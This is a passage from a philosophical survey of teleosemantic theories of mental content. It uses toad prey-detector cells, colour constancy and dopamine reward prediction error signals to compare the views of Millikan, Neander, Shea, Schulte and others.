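Later recordings from freely moving toads made the case much stronger. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that a T5.2 cell's firing rate rose steeply when a stripe entered its part of the visual field lengthwise, and the toad turned shortly after the rate peaked. When the same stripe crossed the field in the other orientation, the cell fired only one or two impulses and the toad stayed still. Electrically stimulating the layer of the tectum that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey when none was present.

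The cells are selective because signals within the tectum excite them, while signals from the pretectal thalamus, where many cells respond to large or crosswise objects, inhibit them. To test this, the researchers used a second electrode to destroy the pretectal thalamus on the side where they were recording. The same T5.2 cell then fired an extremely strong burst of impulses even for the crosswise stripe, and the toad turned towards it. Toads with such damage treat every moving object as prey and no longer flee from anything.

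*Activation of the hypothalamic feeding centre upon visual prey detection* also cites the finding that such toads hunt large things they would normally avoid, but it reports that the pretectum seems to work in the opposite way in zebrafish larvae. So other animals' circuits can't be assumed to work as the toad's does. Even among frogs and toads, the preference for lengthwise stripes is clearest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs.

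### What the toad's signal represents

To apply Neander's first condition, we need to know what selection favoured the toad's visual system for responding to. Recordings show only what the system responds to now. But young toads prefer wormlike objects as soon as they leave the water, before they have caught any prey, while tadpoles, which eat plants, have no such preference. So it is reasonable to think that the preference is inherited and that selection favoured it because wormlike things were often edible. On Neander's theory, then, activity in a T5.2 cell represents something wormlike moving in a certain place.

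Ewert's recordings also bear on the condition about means. As a square circled a freely moving toad, cells in the retina responded to the visual angle it filled, so a small square close by and a larger one farther away could have the same effect on them. Cells in the tectum responded to the square's actual size. The toad's brain evidently corrects for distance, which would make little sense if the purpose of the whole process were to respond to the image on the retina. This is what one would expect if selection favoured the response to the image as a means, though it doesn't prove that it did.

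The toad's signal has to represent where the object is as well as what it is like. Location is a problem for Dretske's 1988 proposal that a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state occurs. The worm is always at least as likely to be somewhere in the left half of the visual field as at one particular spot there, so the proposal favours vague locations, although the toad can aim much more precisely.

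Neander usually describes the content as "small, dark, moving thing", and "wormlike" is close enough for her purposes. The word "dark" is not quite accurate. Toads also respond to white stripes on a black background and prefer them moving lengthwise, although the preference is weaker. They tend to aim at the leading end of a black stripe, but at the trailing end of a white one, and snap behind it. A more careful description would mention contrast with the background instead of darkness. This changes the details of Neander's proposal but not her disagreement with Millikan.

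### The argument from cognitive science

In 2006 Neander argued that "frog food" is the wrong content for the purposes of vision science. According to mainstream theories of vision, a brain first represents visible surfaces and only afterwards, if at all, the invisible properties they are evidence for. Millikan's theory can imply that the toad's visual state represents an invisible property and no visible ones. *How Frogs See the World*, which tests Millikan's theory on this case, also concludes that the content doesn't include being frog food.

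In the stripe experiments, a T5.2 cell fires at a moving cardboard stripe in one orientation and hardly at all in the other. The content "wormlike and moving" describes the difference that the cell is sensitive to. The content "toad food" can't help to explain the cell's response, because cardboard is inedible and the content would be false of the stripe in both orientations. Nor does it explain why an edible worm has no such effect if it isn't moving in the right way.

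A defender of Millikan could reply that content is supposed to explain why snapping succeeds when it does, and that food explains this better than shape. Neander answers that a science of vision "is primarily concerned with explaining visual processing". Both explanations are legitimate, so her argument supports "wormlike" only if the content of a visual state should help explain visual processing rather than how animals feed themselves.

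The scientists' descriptions mostly favour Neander's view. Wang and Arbib (1991), who modelled the toad's brain, describe T5.2 firing as signalling "the presence of a worm-like stimulus". Ewert prefers the name "prey-detectors" to "worm detectors", which sounds closer to Millikan's view. But he defines the prey category by shape and movement, so that it includes any potential prey that is narrow and moves lengthwise, such as beetles, woodlice, worms and millipedes.

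*A Mark of the Mental* gives a more general argument for what Neander calls informational teleosemantics, the view that content depends on functions of responding to things or carrying information about them. Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* sets out the argument's six premises, paraphrased below in plainer terms.

1. Physiologists explain bodies and brains by dividing them into parts with proper functions, in a sense of "function" that allows for malfunction.
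2. Some of the brain's proper functions are cognitive.
3. Cognitive scientists rely on the same notion of function when they explain cognition.
4. They also assume that cognition involves processing information.
5. This information is natural information, which can't be false.
6. Cognitive science therefore posits states that are about things, because they carry information, and that can be wrong, because they have functions.

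Neander concludes that the explanations scientists already give support her kind of theory. Her name for what premise 6 describes is "normative aboutness".

Egan denies premise 3, and with it premise 6. She argues that computational theories explain an ability by finding a mathematical function that the brain computes. One of her examples is David Marr's theory of how we see edges. Marr holds that the visual system smooths the pattern of light on the retina and calculates how quickly the intensity changes from point to point. In our surroundings, abrupt changes tend to mark the boundaries of objects, so the calculation helps us see those boundaries. This explanation does not depend on how the mechanism evolved.

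Egan also thinks such theories can account for mistakes without history. Suppose states of a machine stand for numbers, and we explain its behaviour by saying that it adds. If it goes from the states for 57 and 43 to the state for 100, it has added correctly. If it goes to the state for 99, it has made a mistake, and if damage puts it into a state that stands for no number, it has simply malfunctioned. The standard of correctness comes from the mathematical function of addition and the assignment of numbers to states.

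She considers Neander's chapter on toads a decisive victory over rival teleosemantic accounts, but argues that it doesn't help teleosemantics. Scientists first find the cells responsible for recognizing prey and work out what activates them. They can say what the cells' function is only after that, and by then the explanation of the toad's ability is essentially complete. She regards even the claim that the cells represent something as a convenient way of describing what they respond to.

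The brain-damaged toad is a difficulty for Egan's view. We can describe its visual system as correctly computing a new, simpler function, on which anything that moves counts as prey. To say that the toad goes wrong when it turns towards the crosswise stripe, we have to judge it by what undamaged toads do. Egan can reply that scientists set out to explain the ability toads have in their normal environment. But if "normal" is purely statistical, a disease that gave most toads the same injury would make the damaged toads the standard.

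Her objection therefore counts more against the claim that cognitive scientists already rely on selected functions than against the claim that such functions determine content. But if experimenters can discover everything they need about T5.2 cells by studying living toads, their success is no evidence for the historical part of Neander's theory. It supports "wormlike" as a description of what the cells respond to, and a theory that doesn't appeal to history could adopt the same description.

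### Malfunction and misrepresentation

Teleosemantics explains error in terms of function, but the toad example shows that misrepresentation and malfunction can each occur without the other. A state misrepresents when its content doesn't fit its target, while malfunction is an item's inability to do what items of its type were selected for doing.

When an experimenter stimulates the tectum of a healthy toad, the toad may snap although nothing is there. If T5.2 cells are active, their activity misrepresents the scene, but no part of the toad is defective. The visual system of a toad with a damaged thalamus is defective, since it reacts to almost anything that moves, but its signal is correct when a worm crawls past. In a blind toad, the visual system malfunctions but produces no signal that could be false.

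A signal can be true even when the system has not performed its function on that occasion. Suppose the experimenter's electrode activates the cells just as a worm happens to crawl through the right spot. The signal is true because the worm fits its content, although the electrode, not the worm, caused the signal. In Neander's theory, the system's function determines what the signal represents, and whether the signal is true depends on what is there.

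The table applies the two theories to a signal that leads a toad to turn or snap. It lists the signal's content as "toad food there" on Millikan's theory and "small, dark, moving thing there" on Neander's.

| What causes the signal | Millikan | Neander |
|---|---|---|
| A fly | true | true |
| A small, dark, inedible pellet moving past | false | true |
| A narrow black cardboard stripe moving lengthwise | false | true |
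| The experimenter's hand, for a toad with a damaged thalamus | false | false |

Both theories count the toad's signal about the hand as false, Millikan's because the hand isn't food and Neander's because it isn't small. But Neander's theory is sometimes the stricter one. If someone waved a thick piece of edible meat in front of the damaged toad, the signal would be true on Millikan's theory because there was food there, but false on Neander's because the meat was the wrong size and shape.

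### Is there enough room for error?

A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and on Neander's theory it misrepresents them, as the last row of the table shows. The frog can therefore be wrong even if its signal doesn't mean "fly" or "food", contrary to what the philosophers who first discussed it often assumed. But the theory also implies, as the middle rows show, that a healthy toad makes no perceptual mistake when it snaps at cardboard, which will disappoint anyone who thinks it does.

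Neander can say that the toad has made no mistake about what the cardboard looks like. Its prey-catching system has failed to feed it, but its eyes have not failed. This is a sensible distinction. People would similarly say that a shopper who bites into a wax apple saw its colour and shape correctly.

A more serious concern is whether healthy perception can ever be wrong on Neander's theory. It can, or else her theory would be the simplest causal theory restricted to healthy animals, with content being whatever their systems respond to. Her conditions allow for error because a system can have dispositions that selection didn't favour it for having. For example, a grey patch surrounded by green can look reddish to someone with normal eyesight. The grey has caused a RED state, but selection presumably favoured the visual system for going into RED in response to red, so the state is false. The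 same may be true in unusual lighting, or when a person with red-green colour blindness sees something green as red.

In the toad, the responses that selection favoured are harder to separate from those that merely came with them. T5.2 cells also respond to squares, though less strongly than to lengthwise stripes, and they fire once or twice even at crosswise stripes. Ewert takes their activity to measure the probability that an object belongs to the prey category. If so, one or two impulses in response to a crosswise stripe might correctly represent that it is unlikely to be prey. The table's "true" and "false" apply only to a response strong enough to make the toad act. Knowing how the cells respond today doesn't tell us exactly which objects selection favoured them for responding to.

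Learning makes this harder. Toads that are regularly fed by hand become less selective and start to treat other moving objects as prey, even without any brain injury. When Ewert's group disabled a forebrain region involved in learning, the toads' original preferences returned. If only natural selection creates response functions, a trained toad that snaps at an empty hand misrepresents it. If learning creates them too, as Dretske and Papineau thought it could create functions, the signal may now be supposed to respond to hands as well, in which case it is true. We can't use Neander's conditions to decide between these answers until we settle which kinds of selection count. Millikan's theory seems to imply, more simply, that the signal is false when the hand is empty and true when it holds a mealworm.

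### Causes without correlations

Millikan objected in 2004 that no one's visual system can have the function of maintaining a correlation that also depends on other people's visual systems. Neander doesn't need to dispute this, because on her theory a visual system's function concerns only what is in front of its own eyes. It performs that function when a red thing there causes it to go into RED, regardless of what other people's visual systems do.

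The reply works only if "information" in premise 5 of her argument is causal, so that a state carries information about whatever caused it. When a hand activates a T5.2 cell in the damaged toad, the cell's activity therefore carries information about the hand and none about a worm. This is the right result for natural information, which can't be false. The activity is still an error because the cell's function is to respond to something else.

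She has another reason to insist on causes. T5.2 activity makes it more probable that something wormlike is present, and also that food is present, since wormlike things are often edible. If the cells' function were to correlate with things, it could include correlating with food, and food could then be part of the content, which she had worked to rule out. A causal notion of information excludes food because only the prey's shape and movement cause the cells to fire. But scientists who measure how much a cell's firing reveals about its surroundings are often interested in correlations. If they are, their use of "information" supports her less than premise 5 suggests.

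### Beyond perception

Millikan and others have pointed out that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow. This would refute Neander's theory if it covered every thought, but she restricts it to sensory and perceptual representations. Thoughts about unicorns raise the same problem, and the same reply works if people can build the concept of a unicorn from simpler ones, such as those of a horse and a horn.

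The restriction protects the theory by leaving most of what needs explaining to a further account of how complex concepts arise from simple ones. A few cases look easy. BACHELOR, for example, may combine MALE, ADULT and NOT MARRIED. But Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that anyone who thinks ordinary concepts are built this way must either find a principled line between what is true by definition and what is true as a matter of fact, or accept that the meaning of each concept depends on all the others a person has. They rejected both options and concluded that almost no concepts expressed by single words have simpler parts. Not everyone is convinced, and some psychologists think that children must somehow work their way up from simple concepts to sophisticated ones. Even so, Kim Sterelny, who restricts his own teleological theory to innate representations, expected "appalling difficulties"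 in extending such a theory to human beliefs and desires.

The theory also has a gap within perception. People can presumably see a shade or shape that none of their ancestors ever saw, and selection can't have favoured a response to something that had never caused a response. Neander's own answer uses second-order similarity, in which similarities among representations match similarities among the things they represent.

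Neander's theory solves part of the original problem, as the crumpled paper in the street shows. What makes an animal a cat is partly hidden, like the food value of a worm, so nobody can see that it is a cat in the way they can see its outline. By Neander's conditions, the visual state that cats normally cause represents something that looks and moves like a cat. If the paper doesn't have a cat's shape but causes that state in bad light, the state is false. But a lifelike mechanical cat would make the state true. Someone who called it a cat would still be mistaken, and the mistake would lie in the concept CAT, whose content these conditions don't determine.

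## 2007 to 2026: theories that combine cause and use

The mechanical cat shows that a theory of representation based only on the causes of a visual state is incomplete. In 2007 Nicholas Shea argued that a theory based only on use is also incomplete, because it can assign a signal a content that the signal carries no information about.

Biologists often explain how a frog got its meal by saying that it correctly represented where the fly was. According to PhilArchive's summary, Shea's *Consumers Need Information* holds that a theory of content should make sense of such explanations if possible. Shea thinks teleosemantics can't do this for simple organisms, whose success is just survival and reproduction. The difficulty appears when we put Millikan's account of truth into the explanation.

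1. The snap fed the frog because the frog's signal was true.
2. The signal is true if and only if the condition holds under which snapping feeds frogs.
3. So the snap fed the frog because the condition held under which snapping feeds frogs.

The last line explains almost nothing. A defender of Millikan can answer that the condition is the presence of food, and that saying the snap worked because there was food is informative. But the food would explain the meal just as well if the frog had snapped by chance, so we still need to know what the signal adds to the explanation.

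An animal with no senses might have an internal trigger that makes it snap at random moments. If food is within reach 10 per cent of the time, each snap uses 1 unit of energy, and each catch provides 20, then a snap gains the animal 1 unit on average, so selection favours having the trigger over never snapping. The snapping mechanism's function is to feed the animal, which it has only ever done when food was within reach. Millikan's steps therefore seem to give the trigger's signal the content "food here now", even though food is just as likely to be there when the trigger doesn't fire.

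Shea proposed an input condition to exclude such cases, and called the resulting theory infotel-semantics. Roughly, a signal has the content C only if

1. C is the condition that explains the success of the behaviour the signal prompts;
2. the signal carries information about C, in the weak sense that C is more likely when the signal occurs; and
3. selection favoured the system partly because its signals carried this information.

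The random trigger fails the second condition. The beaver's splash meets it even though most splashes are false alarms, so Shea can still agree with Millikan that a signal may usually be false. He can also say that the frog's signal helps explain how the frog gets its meal, because the signal tends to make the frog snap when food is there.

Millikan might exclude the random trigger by saying that it and the tongue never evolved to work together. But if evolving to work together requires the timing of the signal to have made a difference, then the signal must have correlated with food. In that case, Shea has made explicit a requirement that was already implicit in Millikan's theory.

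The input condition does little to determine a signal's content, since the frog's signal carries this weak kind of information about all the candidates. Pietroski's kimu example doesn't help us choose between theories here either, since red on a hill was correlated with the absence of snorf.

### Task functions and exploitable relations

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Shea developed a broader theory from case studies of "subpersonal" representations, which belong to parts of a brain rather than to the whole person. He calls it varitel semantics because it allows functions to have different sources and states to get their content from different relations.

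The theory starts from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and some process has stabilized it. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A process stabilizes an outcome if the system now tends to produce it because of what happened when it did so before. Honeybees, for example, bring nectar back to the hive from different directions, and natural selection has stabilized this because hives whose foragers dance collect more nectar.

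Natural selection is one stabilizing process, and learning from feedback is another, as when a rat keeps pressing a lever that has produced food. An outcome can also become stable because it helps an individual organism survive and so keep producing it. For artefacts, a designer's intentions can stabilize outcomes. Landau and Keren (2026) report in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Swampman therefore represents nothing when he first stands up, but can acquire content by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback.

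Shea's theory also weakens Peters's objection about the first animal with a useful new sensory state. If survival can stabilize an outcome within one lifetime, the state can have content in that first animal, except at the very beginning, and in its descendants without any delay.

Task functions determine what counts as success. Shea works out what an inner state represents by asking how the system achieves that success, and in particular which relations between its states and the world it exploits. One such relation is correlation. The frog's signal correlates with both a pattern of light on the retina and the position of a fly. The correlation with the light helps explain how the frog catches flies only because the light correlates with the fly's position. The correlation with the fly's position explains the frog's success directly, so the signal represents the fly's position.

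The other relation is a match of structure. A rat's hippocampus contains cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the pattern of connections matches the layout of the maze, and the rat can use it to plan a route. Such matches are so easy to find that they can't fix content by themselves, so Shea counts a match only if later processing is sensitive to the relations among the inner states and the match helps explain how the system performs its task. Even if the connections matched the maze, the rat would have no map unless something in its brain responded to which cells activate which.

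However, the content now depends on how we describe the task. If the frog's task is to catch small moving things, the correlation with small moving things explains its success most directly. If its task is to feed itself, the correlation with food explains its success better. Selection stabilized both outcomes. Papineau faced the same choice when he made the frog's content depend on which of its systems we are considering.

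### Schulte on constancy

Peter Schulte wanted to improve Neander's theory without bringing in consumers. Neander argues that perception represents the distant object because animals respond to light as a means of responding to objects. Schulte thinks this explanation is inadequate. According to Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Schulte proposed in 2018 to rely instead on perceptual constancy, a perceptual system's ability to respond in the same way to the same property even as the stimulation changes.

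Schulte's example is a toad that sees an object 1 centimetre high. The object's image fills 2 degrees of the toad's visual field when it is about 29 centimetres away and 32 degrees when it is less than 2 centimetres away. The toad's prey-detecting cells normally respond in both cases. If this was also true of ancestral toads, an object of the right kind was present every time selection favoured the response, but no single pattern on the retina was. Schulte concludes that the visual system has the function of responding to the object and not to any particular pattern.

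A critic could join all the retinal patterns with "or", as Loewer did with the routes by which Dretske's learner detects something. Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the least disjunctive. He also requires the most immediate cause, so that the content is the worm and not, say, the rain that brought it to the surface.

Balthazar points out that constancy must have operated during selection. If ancestral toads had always met their prey at the same distance and in the same light, the same retinal pattern would have been present each time. The toads' unused ability to cope with other distances would then make no difference to the content.

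### Balthazar's objection from colour

Balthazar's main objection is based on how constancy works. The amount of light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on it and what proportion it reflects. A white object in dim light can therefore send the eye as much light as a grey object in bright light, and the visual system has to tell them apart. One simple mechanism treats the brightest region in view as white and classifies the other regions by comparison.

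In Balthazar's example, two surfaces fill the whole field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half.

| Lighting | Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | How they look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A white, B grey |
| Dim and even | 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A white, B grey |
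| Uneven | 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | A grey, B white |

Without constancy, A would look grey when the light dimmed. With it, A looks white in both kinds of even light, and Schulte would say this is because A's whiteness is the only thing that stayed the same. But the region of light from A also stayed the brightest in view. The viewer's experience depends on this relation, not on the amount of light. A sends 3 units to the eye in both the dim and the uneven lighting, but it looks white only in the dim lighting, where no other region is brighter.

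The relation therefore meets Schulte's requirement as well as whiteness does. If ancestral viewers had this mechanism, selection favoured a system that responded to the brightest region of the light whenever it responded to a white surface. The immediacy condition makes the problem worse, because the light is closer to the experience than the surface is.

Schulte could reply that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest region, because being the brightest is a relation to other regions. Balthazar answers that the physical causes of colour are relational too. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present energy level and a vacant one. In a material with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts, the electrons absorb light of those energies, and the rest returns to the viewer. Schulte might appeal instead to the surface's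 general disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, but that disposition looks disjunctive because many different physical arrangements can produce it.

The objection is strongest for very simple visual systems. Real colour vision probably uses many clues at once, and Balthazar assumes that the argument applies there too. But the patterns of light that such a system attributes to white surfaces may have nothing in common that we can state without listing them. Schulte's naturalness condition would then work as he intended.

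The uneven lighting suggests that constancy is not enough to settle what a simple system represents. If the experience represented only the brightest region, a viewer who sees B as white would be making no mistake. We count it as a mistake because the mechanism's purpose is to keep track of surfaces. Neander's claim about means and ends implies that it is a mistake, as does Shea's appeal to the task, but constancy alone does not.

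### Millikan returns to the frog

In *How Frogs See the World*, Schulte had also objected that philosophers kept appealing to intuitions about what the frog represents. He considered this strategy dubious and proposed an empirical test instead. New theories of the case have continued to appear, including Withrington's "causal-behavioral teleosemantics" in *Frogs recognize prey* (2024).

In a 2024 article, "Teleosemantics and the Frogs", Millikan rejected the assumption that teleosemantics is plausible only if it gives a single definite answer about what the signal in a frog's optic nerve represents. She also complained that the very large literature on this question had passed on a simplified version of her position.

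She has a good case on the first point. On her theory, a signal's content depends on its consumer, so a question about the signal alone may have no definite answer. But critics chose the frog because it seemed simple enough to test the theory on. If the theory leaves open what the frog's signal represents, its supporters need to show in which cases it does determine a definite content, and why.

### Does function give rise to content at all?

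Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think all these theories explain something other than content. They are radical enactivists, who hold that the simplest minds deal with their surroundings without representing them. In books published in 2013 and 2017, they agree with teleosemanticists that flies reliably cause a certain state in the frog, that the state triggers snapping, and that selection favoured the state for these reasons. But they think the state's function may only be to guide the frog's response, which falls far short of representing that "things stand thus and so". They call the problem of explaining how anything comes to represent in this way the Hard Problem of Content, and they think the answer lies in social practices such as making claims.

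Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection combines two demands. Hutto and Myin want representations to be capable of truth and falsity, and also to represent things in a particular way, as when someone thinks of the same man as Mark Twain or as Samuel Clemens. Philosophers call this second feature intensionality. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the first demand and doesn't have to meet the second.

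The objection about truth assumes that teleosemantics explains content as correlation plus function. The number of rings in a tree correlates with the tree's age, but giving the rings the function of correlating with age wouldn't obviously make them true or false. Mann and Pain answer that Millikan's theory starts from a mapping rule, not from existing correlations. The rule depends on what the sender and the receiver evolved to do together, and a signal that doesn't follow it is false.

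They leave Neander and Dretske to defend themselves. But the objection doesn't fit Neander's theory well, because she deliberately based content on responses to causes rather than on correlations.

Mann and Pain also discuss John Haugeland's example of the objection. Some birds have evolved to reject anything that triggers their yellow-detector, because the poisonous butterflies around them are mostly yellow. A rare pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the detector, although the striped butterflies are generally edible. Haugeland claims that the birds don't mistake the stripes for yellow, because the stripes trigger the detector in every normal bird, and so nothing in the birds' biology makes yellow, specifically, the detector's target.

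Mann and Pain reply that Haugeland's own requirement for genuine representation, a commitment to treating objects as consistent, might itself be a matter of function. A more direct reply is that Haugeland's argument relies on a detector's target being whatever sets it off in normal birds, which Millikan and Neander both reject. Rejecting striped butterflies never benefited the birds, so it doesn't explain why selection favoured the detector. The signal means something like "poisonous" on Millikan's theory and "yellow" on Neander's, and either way it is false of the striped butterflies.

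Hutto and Myin could insist that when there is no fly, the frog's signal is unsuccessful but not false. Mann and Pain suspect that this would be a dispute about words, since both sides describe the same mechanism and agree that it has a function and can fail. They add that describing signals as true or false is justified because it explains why the receiver succeeds or fails. Shea argued that this kind of explanation is circular unless the signal also carries information, so Mann and Pain's reply is more convincing if we accept his input condition.

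The demand for intensionality comes from a puzzle that goes back to Gottlob Frege. In Mann and Pain's version, Fred reads in the newspaper that Mark Twain has died and is only mildly interested. Later his grocer tells him that Sam Clemens has died, and Fred is upset, because Clemens was a well-loved neighbour. Fred doesn't know that Twain and Clemens were the same man. His two beliefs are true under the same condition, so it seems that something else in their content must explain why only one upsets him.

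Millikan proposes that Fred has two mental vehicles for one man. She calls them unicepts, and their function is to help him recognize the same thing again and collect what he learns about it. One of Fred's unicepts responds to the name "Clemens" and to the sight of his neighbour, and the other responds to "Twain" and to "the author of *Huckleberry Finn*". The news from the grocer upsets him because it activates the unicept connected with his affection for his neighbour. This explains the difference without the second kind of content that the case was meant to require, though it doesn't prove that no such content exists.

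### Does teleosemantics presuppose a user?

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system that represents nothing can first come to represent something, a question Wu thinks large language models have made urgent. Wu accepts that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation. But selection gives a state content only if the animal also uses the state in the right way, and Wu argues that such use already requires an organized user of representations. If so, teleosemantics would explain what an existing representation is about, but not how representation began.

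Wu distinguishes this from ordinary incompleteness. Every theory leaves something unexplained, which is a problem only when the theory assumes part of what it has to explain.

For simple signals, it isn't clear that teleosemantics assumes a mechanism that already treats a state as being about something. Suppose a chemical in the water changes the state of a molecule in a bacterium, at first without affecting how the bacterium moves. A mutation then connects the molecule to the bacterium's means of swimming, so that it swims towards the chemical. Food is often found there, so bacteria with the connection leave more descendants. After enough generations, the molecule's state has the function of guiding the bacterium to food. At the start, the swimming mechanism had to be able to respond to the molecule, but it didn't have to treat the molecule's state as being about anything.

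Wu requires a more demanding kind of representation. The system has to be sensitive to what its states are about, and its own organization has to let it register an error as an error, without an outside observer. Such states typically support inference and combine to form new thoughts. The bacterium has nothing like this, and a frog that snaps at pellets may not either. Wu says this demand comes from the theories themselves, which set out to explain cognition. That seems fair to Millikan's claims about human thought, where she relies on concept-forming mechanisms whose origin she doesn't fully explain. It seems less fair to her claims about beavers and bees, which require only that a signal can be false, not that anyone can detect the error.

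### Pluralism about content

One response to all these disagreements is pluralism about what gives representations their content, which Shea argues for in *Naturalising Representational Content*. His later theory is also pluralist, since a state may get its content from a correlation in one system and from a match of structure in another.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, reach a similar position by comparing how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". They admit that there may be no definition that even they would all accept. They describe three levels.

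- At the first level, a representation is any inner state that carries information about something. A person's heart rate represents how excited they are.
- At the second, the information also has to be useful for the system's goals or in a form that the system could use. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it a good deal before it can easily use that information.
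- At the third, the system actually has to use the state, so that the state makes a difference to what the system does.

Baker and colleagues think the higher levels suit different research, not that they are more correct. A computer scientist can compare the layers of a neural network at the first level without deciding what any layer is for. But the first level can't account for error. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will at first reach to the wrong side for things. Their visual states carry just as much information as before, so measuring the amount of information can't reveal that those states misrepresent where things are.

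If pluralism is correct, Neander's "wormlike" can be the right content for the science of vision, and Millikan's "food" can be the right content for explaining how toads feed themselves. Hutto and Myin can also be right that having either content is different from making a claim, as people do. But to accept pluralism, each side has to give up the idea that the others have simply misdescribed representation.

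Pluralism about content doesn't settle whether explanations of vision depend on a history of selection, which Egan denies. Allowing several kinds of content doesn't solve the disjunction problem either. If "wormlike" is the content that matters for explaining vision, something still has to make it "wormlike" and not "wormlike or a hand", and the same is true of "food".

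## 1997 to 2025: what the brain's reward prediction error represents

Nicholas Shea has argued that the reward prediction error, another well-studied signal, is about the brain's own expectations, whereas the toad's prey signal is about something outside the toad. A short formula describes the reward prediction error, so a theory of content has more detail to draw on than it had with the frog.

### Learning from errors

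A rat that can press either of two levers does better if it can tell how much food each one usually brings. One way to do this is to store an estimate for each lever and correct it after every press. Starkweather and Uchida describe a rule of this kind, which psychologists call the Rescorla-Wagner model. The correction is proportional to the difference between the reward the animal gets and the reward it predicted. If r is the reward, V is the stored value estimate and δ is the reward prediction error, then

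δ = r − V

new V = V + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose V is 0.40, α is 0.1, and a press brings one pellet, so r is 1. The error is 0.60 and the estimate rises to 0.46. If the next press brings nothing, the error is −0.46 and the estimate falls to 0.414. Over many presses, the estimate hovers around the average number of pellets per press. If the lever delivers one pellet on half the presses, errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out once V reaches 0.5.

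This rule treats each press as a complete episode, but rewards often arrive some time after the first sign of them. Computer scientists developed a more general method, temporal-difference learning, which also counts the reward that the animal can now expect:

δ = r + V(next state) − V(state)

A state is a situation, such as hearing a tone. (The full version usually gives later rewards less weight.) Suppose that a tone sounds at unpredictable moments and juice always follows a second later. After training, the value of hearing the tone is 1 and the value of just waiting is close to 0. The formula then gives these errors:

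| Event | r | V(next state) | V(state) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice follows the tone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice follows the tone | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Juice arrives without a tone | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

### The dopamine recordings

Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues had recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that the recordings matched the pattern of a reward prediction error. The neurons fire at a steady background rate, but when juice arrived without warning, they fired a burst. When a light or sound had announced the juice, they fired the burst after the cue, and the juice didn't change their firing rate. If the juice then failed to arrive, they fired less than usual. According to *The marketing firm and consumer choice*, this dip comes precisely when the animal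 would have expected the reward.

The dip is the most revealing of these results because nothing happens outside the monkey at that moment, so the change must depend on something inside it that tracks when the juice is due. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about Shea's paper of the same title, calls the experiments decisive against the popular idea that dopamine is a pleasure molecule. If dopamine simply registered reward, an expected drink would have caused a burst and a flash of light would not.

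Studies of human brain scans usually look for activity that correlates with the errors a particular model predicts. *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model* (Rutledge, Dean and colleagues, 2010) points out that an area might show that correlation without encoding the error. It therefore uses a method from economics to test the whole class of reward prediction error models at once. Even a perfect correlation with δ would not settle what the signal represents.

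### Shea's argument

A metarepresentation is a representation of another representation. Many researchers consider forming one a sophisticated ability, and they disagree about whether any animals besides dolphins and some primates can represent their own psychological states. In *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, Shea (2012; in print 2014) argued that these signals are a much simpler and widespread kind of metarepresentation. They occur in humans, other primates and rodents, and perhaps even in insects.

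Shea's test for metarepresentation is fairly strict. A signal counts if the condition for its being correct or satisfied concerns the content of another representation. A note that page 40 of a guidebook gives the wrong opening time passes, because it is about the page's content, whereas a note that the page is torn does not. The animal doesn't need a concept of representation.

On his view, the reward prediction error passes this test in two ways. Its descriptive content is that the reward just received differs by a certain amount from the average reward that the animal's value estimate represents for that action. Its directive content is that the estimate should go up or down in proportion to that difference. It is therefore one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, like the hen's food call.

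Pain and Mann describe the model behind this claim, a simple version of what computer scientists call an actor-critic system. It stores an expected payoff for each action and chooses actions in proportion to those payoffs. After each action, the error signal adjusts the stored payoff. The case for Shea's interpretation can be put in terms of the signal's consumer:

1. The consumer is the mechanism that revises the stored value.
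2. Its function is to bring the stored value close to the average reward, which helps the animal choose well.
3. Adding αδ to the stored value does this reliably only if δ is the difference between the reward received and the reward the stored value represents.
4. That difference is therefore the condition under which the signal is correct.

To see why the third step holds, suppose the signal tracked only the reward. With a lever that always delivers one pellet and α at 0.1, the estimate would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, then to 0.60. After the seventh press it would exceed one pellet, and it would keep rising. The learning rule works because the signal shrinks as the estimate approaches the reward.

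A correct signal can still make an estimate worse. If a lever delivers a pellet one time in ten and the estimate is already 0.1, a lucky pellet produces a correct error of 0.9 and raises the estimate to 0.19. The rule succeeds over many presses, but not on every one. The signal could therefore mean either that the latest reward was higher than the estimate or that the estimate is too low. After a lucky pellet, the first is true and the second is false. This resembles the dispute over whether the toad's signal means "wormlike" or "food", since the first candidate is what the signal tracks most closely and the second is what makes the correction useful. But both candidates concern the content of an estimate, so either would support Shea's main claim.

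### Could the signal be about the world instead?

A sceptic may try to explain the same facts without metarepresentation by saying that the signal means only that this press yielded more pellets than recent presses did. That would be a first-order content, about levers and pellets. This alternative is serious because the value estimate is itself built from past rewards. After many presses, the estimate is close to an average of those rewards, weighted toward recent ones, so any signal that correlates with the difference between the current reward and the estimate also correlates with the difference between the current reward and that average.

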